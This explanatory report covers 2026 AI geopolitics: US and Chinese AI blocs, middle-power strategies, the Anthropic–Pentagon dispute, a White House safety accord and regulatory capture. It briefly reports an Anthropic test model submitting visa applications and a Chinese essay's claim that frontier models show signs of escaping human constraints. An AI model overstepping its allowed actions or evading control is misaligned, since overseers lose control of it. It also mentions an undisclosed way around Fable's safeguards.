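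States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes a brief in which 18 scholars compare the orders to the way leaders in autocracies and weakening democracies target lawyers to disable their opponents. If the scholars are right, the firms were deciding whether to give in to a government that was also trying to weaken the protection that makes giving in safe. The four victories show that this protection still largely worked, at least for firms willing to use it.

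An agency under pressure to stop checking an AI company would usually be in a weaker position than these firms. Perkins Coie could hire lawyers, sue in its own name and pay for the case from its own income. A benefits ministry could sue its supplier for breaking a contract, but if the pressure came from its own government, it would normally need that government's permission to resist. Its inspectors or the people whose benefits it had wrongly stopped might have to bring the case instead.

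## How countries are aligning with the leading AI powers

Since late 2025, dozens of governments have joined an AI bloc led by the United States or one started by China, and Kazakhstan has joined both. Unlike American law firms, which could ask a court to protect them from their own government, a country that loses access to a foreign AI model has no court to turn to. Its position is therefore closer to that of the states Walt and Schweller studied.

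### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement about widening access to AI and encouraging its use.

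Ten members went further in November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they promised to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from hostile control, and proposed five working groups. The State Department called the meeting a founders' retreat, although three of the ten (India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) had joined after the launch. The EU, which had also joined by then, did not sign.

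The money on offer is less certain than the announcements suggest. In IANS's *AI security* (2026), the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, mentions a $50 million logistics project for Panama and a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University. The State Department also plans a $250 million fund. But in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent, and the public listing for the Panama project showed funding of $0. Members are probably more interested in American chips, models and investment. Some may also fear being left out. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis of India's membership, some observers see the group as a "club" whose members could control bottlenecks in the chip supply chain.

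China's bloc is newer and more formal. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that its founders, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The intergovernmental organisation will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Members hope for a say in global AI standards. China has also given grants or loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, which gives many of them a separate reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

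China presents its organisation as open to everyone and the American one as closed. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes China's openness to Beijing still having to build a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies.

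### Kazakhstan and the American warning

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he was in Shanghai to help found the Chinese organisation. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) describes what Kazakhstan could lose by choosing between them. The country has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chip company Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025. The country can also bargain with its critical minerals and cheap electricity.

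"Everyone is hedging," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told reporters, though she called her country's position "very precarious". American officials had already started to object to this hedging. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) revealed a draft State Department letter to dozens of countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that the draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that members cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not find out whether the department would send the letter.

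By October the department was making the threat openly. It said that Pax Silica could not trust members "substantively engaging" in projects built on a "competing vision" for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The word "substantively" allows for exceptions. Kazakhstan was still in both groups in late October, and Singapore was considering joining China's organisation a few weeks before it signed the San Francisco Declaration. If Washington tolerates such cases, the warning will have had little effect.

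Neither the draft nor the October statement names China. Brookings points out that the draft's wording could also cover a joint project among European and Asian democracies. Applying it that way would demand much more of allies than staying out of a Chinese organisation, because it would discourage them from building an alternative to either power.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

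Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the United States cut off foreign access to the company's best models. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, uses the episode to show how much other countries depend on decisions made in Washington.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government letter received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic, which was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, believed that officials had heard of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company had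 an interest in playing down the risk, and it argued that the method had only uncovered minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It still complied, and switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

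OpenAI faced a restriction in the same period, but accounts differ on how firm it was. Sobhan (2026) writes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, while Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release.

Alliance with the United States did not protect countries from losing access. Britain and Japan had helped found Pax Silica, but their citizens were cut off along with everyone else's. According to the published accounts, Washington and Anthropic negotiated the end of the cut-off without the foreign governments that had lost access.

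The short duration is not very reassuring either, because American customers also lost the models, which probably added to the pressure for a quick settlement. If AI companies learn to separate foreign users from domestic ones, a future order could cut off only foreign users. However, Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so most users abroad still had access to AI, though of lower quality.

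Dependent states could reasonably respond to the cut-off either by seeking alternatives to American AI or by moving closer to Washington, so that it takes them into account before issuing another order. The EU did a little of both, though not clearly because of the cut-off. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signing on 25 June, while the controls were still in force, and said that membership would contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty". But the Commission had already proposed a law on 3 June that would let public bodies consider more than price when buying cloud and AI services.

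### Four routes for middle powers

A middle power has economic or diplomatic weight but cannot build the most capable AI alone. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four ways for such countries to gain more control. They can align with the US or China, share resources with each other, hedge among suppliers, or specialise in something the two leaders need.

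The UAE chose to align with the United States, giving up the aim of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American project to build huge data centres. It had capital, energy and a useful location to offer, so it could negotiate good terms. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state", but warns that aligned countries may have to adopt their patron's standards and do without its rivals' technology. It advises such countries to put the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending access, and to keep enough experts to evaluate foreign systems themselves.

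EU members jointly fund supercomputers and research, and they apply common rules under the AI Act. Together they can bargain more effectively with American companies than any member could alone, although most still depend on those companies for cloud services and advanced models.

Chatham House uses Japan as its example of hedging. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, works with domestic companies such as SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models for government. Hedging requires officials with the skill to make different suppliers' systems work together, and it can make all of those suppliers suspicious. It also leaves some dependence on the United States. Noetra, a Japanese venture backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing AI for robots and factories, but Brookings reports that it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which can fall under American export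 rules.

The Netherlands has benefited from the specialisation of one company, ASML, which is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Countries can lose such an advantage before they recognise it. Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, and Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss.

Brookings' figures show why no middle power can outspend the leaders. Private investment in AI reached almost $286 billion in the United States in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU's plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories" would combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from investors, which together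 is about 5 percent of what the five companies expect to spend in 2026.

European governments have far more influence as customers than as investors. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so moving 1 percent of that to European AI would provide €20 billion, twice the public money for the gigafactories. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to commit part of their purchasing to each other's suppliers. This plan is more realistic than matching American investment, but hospitals and power companies would sometimes pay more for a less capable system. It would also require several governments to keep their promises for years, and EU governments already compete to host the data centres.

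### The speed of progress and the gap

The best route also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy proposes four scenarios, based on whether the most capable models improve quickly or slowly and whether the gap between them and open-source or other cheap alternatives (the "frontier premium") is large or small. The scenarios are "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

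In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the leaders are far ahead. One company or a few develop systems that others cannot copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies restrict the best models because of their military and cyber capabilities. Some government agencies in allied countries might get access, but the public would not. Many middle powers meet two of Walt's conditions for joining a power they fear, because they are weak compared with the United States and lack a strong alternative ally. In this scenario they would also meet the third, because the contest would look nearly decided.

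When the gap between American and open models is small, a country that loses access to the American ones can switch with little loss, so the United States gains less from threatening to cut it off. The pace of AI progress then mainly affects how quickly the country has to adapt its economy. The Kimi K3 test suggested that the gap may be large for a country's cyber-defence agency but small for its benefits ministry.

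Governments do not know which scenario they will face, so Winter-Levy looks for policies that help in most of them, and favours becoming an indispensable part of the supply chain. Brookings agrees that Europe, Japan and South Korea make equipment and materials the United States needs, but warns that treating these as leverage would invite confrontation. The disagreement is partly about tone, because a supplier's importance can restrain Washington without anyone mentioning it. But this works only if American officials believe that the supplier's government might one day restrict sales.

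### Which of these countries are bandwagoning?

The alliance labels fit some of these countries better than others, and they fit most easily when a country has made one large choice.

| Country or bloc | What it has done | Closest label | Where the label strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Tied its AI plans to American companies for privileged access | Bandwagoning for gain | It negotiated from strength |
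| Kazakhstan | Joined both blocs | Hedging | The United States may not allow it to continue |
| Indonesia | Joined the Chinese organisation but wants American technology too | Hedging | It has joined only one bloc |
| Japan | Joined Pax Silica, buys American chips and funds its own models | Balancing against China, hedging among suppliers | It still depends on American chips |
| EU | Pools computing and rules, and joined Pax Silica | Balancing against dependence on both powers | It has also moved closer to one of them |

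Japan is difficult to classify because it faces two dangers, Chinese pressure on its supplies and growing dependence on the American companies that control its chips and cloud services. Walt would call joining Pax Silica balancing because it may help Japan resist the Chinese pressure, while Waltz would call it bandwagoning because it means joining the stronger coalition. Neither definition covers Japan's dependence on American companies, which could leave its government unable to refuse them even as it balances against China.

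Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, said that true technological sovereignty comes from "Collaborative Sovereignty and deep alliances", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). A critic could describe the same facts as dependence, so governments' own descriptions do not settle the matter. It would be more useful to know whether Israel could still reject an American system or replace it at a tolerable cost.

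Some countries may be choosing AI suppliers for price and quality rather than for strategic reasons. In September, the Saudi company Humain launched a platform that uses an open Chinese model, while Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. A government might do this to protect itself from both the United States and China, but it might also just want a cheap model and good hardware.

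Under the test used for institutions, a country bandwagons if it gives up a working power in return for safety or gain. Signing Pax Silica alone does not meet this test, because a member can promise to secure its chip supplies and still inspect an American model. The UAE comes closer, because alignment as Chatham House describes it means giving up rival suppliers. Kazakhstan would meet the test if it left the Chinese organisation to keep its American investment.

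### Attempts to check AI itself

These alignments are mostly responses to other states, but Britain has proposed an agreement about the technology itself. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

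That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, gave a similar warning. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

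The historian Paul Schroeder would probably have seen the compact as an attempt to "transcend" a conflict through shared rules. The compact is still only a proposal, and an essay in a party journal does not commit the Chinese government to anything. Neither gives anyone the power to inspect or stop a model, but both weaken the argument that one side must race because the other does not take the danger seriously. The rivalry between the blocs could still undo any agreement. Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration two weeks before Burnham's announcement, and American officials might regard rules that China helped to write as part of a "competing vision".

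#### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to seek dominance, so the deterrent relies on threats rather than agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

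In their reply, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could tell how close a rival was to success or be confident that an attack would set it back for long. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr worried in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that threats of sabotage could make the competition less stable.

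The comparison with nuclear weapons is the weakest part of the proposal. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Under the proposal, a government would have to strike a nuclear-armed rival first, based on what its spies believed about an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that powerful states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to agree in advance on what would provoke it. That is a good reason for rivals to communicate, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

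Such a system would also affect countries outside the AI race. The UAE and Kazakhstan want to host large data centres because these bring investment and influence. If the United States and China came to see each other's data centres as targets, hosting one for either side would become much more dangerous.

### What alignment does to a country's own rules

Alignment can add rules as well as remove them. The Netherlands required export licences for more of ASML's chip-making machines from September 2023, after reaching an understanding with the United States and Japan about limiting China's access. The Dutch government had its own security reasons, but the case shows a limit of specialising, since Washington can press a small country to use its position in the supply chain for American purposes. The San Francisco Declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of national policies to protect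 sensitive technology.

Rules that burden American companies face the opposite pressure. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed. This is an unusually clear case of a country giving up a rule under pressure, though the rule was about tax rather than AI. Dropping the tax gave Canada little lasting protection, since Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods about a month later.

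Pax Silica could bring similar pressure to AI law. One of the working groups its members proposed in San Francisco would cover "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Nearly three dozen countries signed the June declaration, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* describes as a statement about regulation. The effect will depend on whether members change their laws to match these policies.

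The EU has revised its AI Act, but American pressure is only one possible reason. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply in August 2026. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to delay most of these rules until December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. They also agreed to tighten the law by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

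The delay to the high-risk rules would have been likely even without American pressure. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had already asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the rules were late. American officials also wanted looser rules. Five days after the Commission's proposal, Lutnick told European ministers that lower steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on changes to the EU's digital laws.

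The choice of which rules to delay is better evidence of Europe's motives than the timing of the delay. The rules on general-purpose models affect American developers most directly, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 as planned. If Europe had mainly been trying to please Washington, it would have postponed those rules first.

Britain fits the pattern of accommodation better. Ministers reportedly delayed its AI bill in 2025 to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and there is still no bill. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wants international principles to come first, although a parliamentary committee called for legislation in September. The compact could give Britain stronger rules than it would risk adopting alone. It could also give ministers a respectable reason to keep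 delaying. That would be buck-passing, because Parliament can require inspections of AI models used in Britain without waiting for the G20.

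## How governments and AI companies check or accommodate each other

A parliament usually needs the developer's cooperation to examine whether an AI model is safe, and often needs the developer's expertise to understand the results. But the developer has to obey the parliament's laws. Each side can therefore put pressure on the other and has reasons to give way.

### What each side can withhold

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal contrasts the roughly $3.3 billion that the US government invested in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with private American investment of more than $109 billion in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because it omits military research and much of the private money pays for commercial products. But private investment has since more than doubled. AI companies also understand their models better than regulators do. Segal thinks the companies could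 set safety standards before governments do, or cut off a weaker state during a dispute over tax or regulation.

American officials already use AI companies' models widely. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By February 2026, more than a million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. According to Segal, the military was using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran while the Pentagon was punishing the company.

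Governments can withhold contracts, but a large developer may not need them. Anthropic's government agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue it reported in February 2026. A government can do more damage by scaring away a company's other customers, restricting its exports or forcing it to supply a product. These powers can constrain developers even where no law covers AI specifically. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that a presidential order gave officials no authority to block a new model. Days after the order, the Commerce Department used licensing rules to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models.

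### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

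In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

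Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

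Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said they were "very close".

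Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and many other agencies had stopped using Claude or begun to remove it. The agencies were obeying the same president rather than following one another, so this was not a cascade of the kind Granovetter described. The ban also did not last everywhere. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it.

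### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that officials had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

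A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a 2–1 decision. In D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. A disagreement over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). At the hearing in May, she had called it "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

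The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". A company that openly limits its product fits the second description more easily.

The judges also disagreed about motive. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. This is good evidence that the contract started the dispute, but it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for non-military work. That attempt is the strongest evidence that he wanted to punish the company. Lin ruled on that wider ban, whereas the appeals court considered only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

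On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

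The government has already benefited from delay. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, describing the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

### How rivals, staff and investors responded

Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company shared Anthropic's limits. On 27 February, the day Trump banned Claude, Altman announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI says the contract allows "all lawful purposes" but its models will run only in the cloud, not on devices such as weapons. OpenAI will also run software to detect forbidden uses, so by its own account it has a technical check that Anthropic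 lacked.

Critics doubted that these protections would hold. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered outsiders no proof. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the contract relied on laws and Pentagon policies that the government could change. OpenAI soon amended the contract to strengthen the limits on domestic surveillance. Altman said he had been trying to calm the dispute but the deal "looked opportunistic", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. Under Schweller's theory, we would expect a rival to take the business, but the deal alone does not show whether Altman wanted the contract, a truce or both.

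Many employees at Google and OpenAI took Anthropic's side. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI staff asked their company to adopt the same limits. An open letter from employees of both companies had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal.

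Investors and competitors also helped Anthropic in court. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest in the company, filed a brief in California. A group that included the Omidyar Network and other investors filed one in Washington, and so did four technology trade associations (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Trade associations let their members oppose the government without each becoming an obvious target. When Trump targeted law firms in 2025, few of the largest firms helped their rivals in this way.

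### Checking a company or joining the government

The Treasury's decision to drop Claude can count as either checking Anthropic or siding with the White House. The department used its power to refuse an AI company's product, but it also did what the president wanted without waiting for evidence that the product was faulty.

The administration's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and that a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product may support has some power over the armed forces. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Anthropic could answer that any company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that limiting the product to lawful uses offers little protection if the law is out of date. Congress could settle the matter by deciding which military uses of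 AI to forbid, instead of leaving that decision to Hegseth or Amodei.

Once the Pentagon can direct what Claude does, it is a controller of the system as well as a customer, and Anthropic's refusal was an attempt to check that control. Replacing the company's two limits with "all lawful uses" would have removed the check without giving the Pentagon any better way to inspect the model. A government that wins a dispute with an AI company can therefore leave the public with less oversight of both.

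### The White House accord and its auditors

Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against the company. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The accord includes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

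The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to the following dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim for an independent committee of its board to meet and review its compliance.

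The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways". But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. In October the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the force's first action to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department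 spokesman. An official who can threaten a company's other business may get more out of a voluntary promise than its wording suggests, but could also go easy on companies that please the president.

#### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring a public company's independent directors to hire its auditor, banning auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, and creating a board to inspect auditors.

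An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence of how much the arrangement matters. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

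Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded a limit on airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result does not show which mattered most.

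No test for AI model safety is as straightforward as measuring smoke, so honest auditors may miss problems and dishonest ones can more easily explain them away. Auditors also need confidential access that only the developer can provide, and they may hope to work for that developer later. The accord asks each company to hire its own auditors. Its board committees could help if they, rather than managers, chose the auditors and received the findings directly. A government could go further by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their tests.

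### Regulatory capture

A regulator can also come to serve the companies it regulates, which is called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the rules they want because they care more about those rules than the public does. Suppose a safety rule would cost six AI companies $100 million each and benefit 300 million people by $3 each. The total benefit of $900 million would exceed the total cost of $600 million. But each company would have a strong reason to lobby against the rule, while few people would contact a legislator over $3.

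Regulatory capture can also happen without improper bargains. A regulator that gets its information and experts from AI companies may come to see the risks as the companies do. This resembles bandwagoning for gain if officials expect jobs or political support in return. If officials just stop questioning what the companies tell them, it resembles deference.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn that people diagnose capture too readily. They would require evidence that the industry tried to influence a rule and that the rule moved away from the public interest as a result. Attempts at influence are easy to show for AI. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent more than $26 million in 2025.

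AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections, but not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a fundraising network that favours light regulation, argues that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help China. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. A company cannot easily capture a regulator if its rivals are paying for the opposite policy, though the spending could still frighten legislators.

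People also move between the industry and government. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and one of Leading the Future's main backers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from the AI company Scale AI. In the other direction, Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. He said he would give his pay to charity, and a government watchdog told him not to lobby ministers for the companies for two years after leaving office. These moves create an opportunity for capture, but they don't prove it has happened, because governments need people who understand AI.

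#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, which has often called for regulation, also drafted a bill of its own. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

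Companies routinely draft bills, and legislators may need their technical help, but rules written with a company's help could fail to address that company's weaknesses. A court would probably struggle to judge whether a catastrophe was imminent without information from the developer, and unlicensed evaluators could have the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors. Still, the draft is evidence only that Anthropic tried to influence the law. Publication exposed the draft to criticism before Congress adopted any of it, and Anthropic promised changes.

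### Resistance from states, courts and critics

State governments have passed AI rules that Congress has not. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million. New York adopted a similar law that December. These laws and the Senate's vote against a moratorium on state AI laws are evidence against the idea that the industry has captured American regulation as a whole.

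They also show what lobbying can achieve. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which leaves developers to write most of their own safety plans. New York's governor likewise got changes that brought her state's bill closer to California's. In its proposed national policy framework (2026), the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, but Congress had not enacted the framework by July 2026.

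Private lawsuits are another check, because a family can bring one without a minister's approval. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility. It introduced parental controls in September, although it said it had already been working on them.

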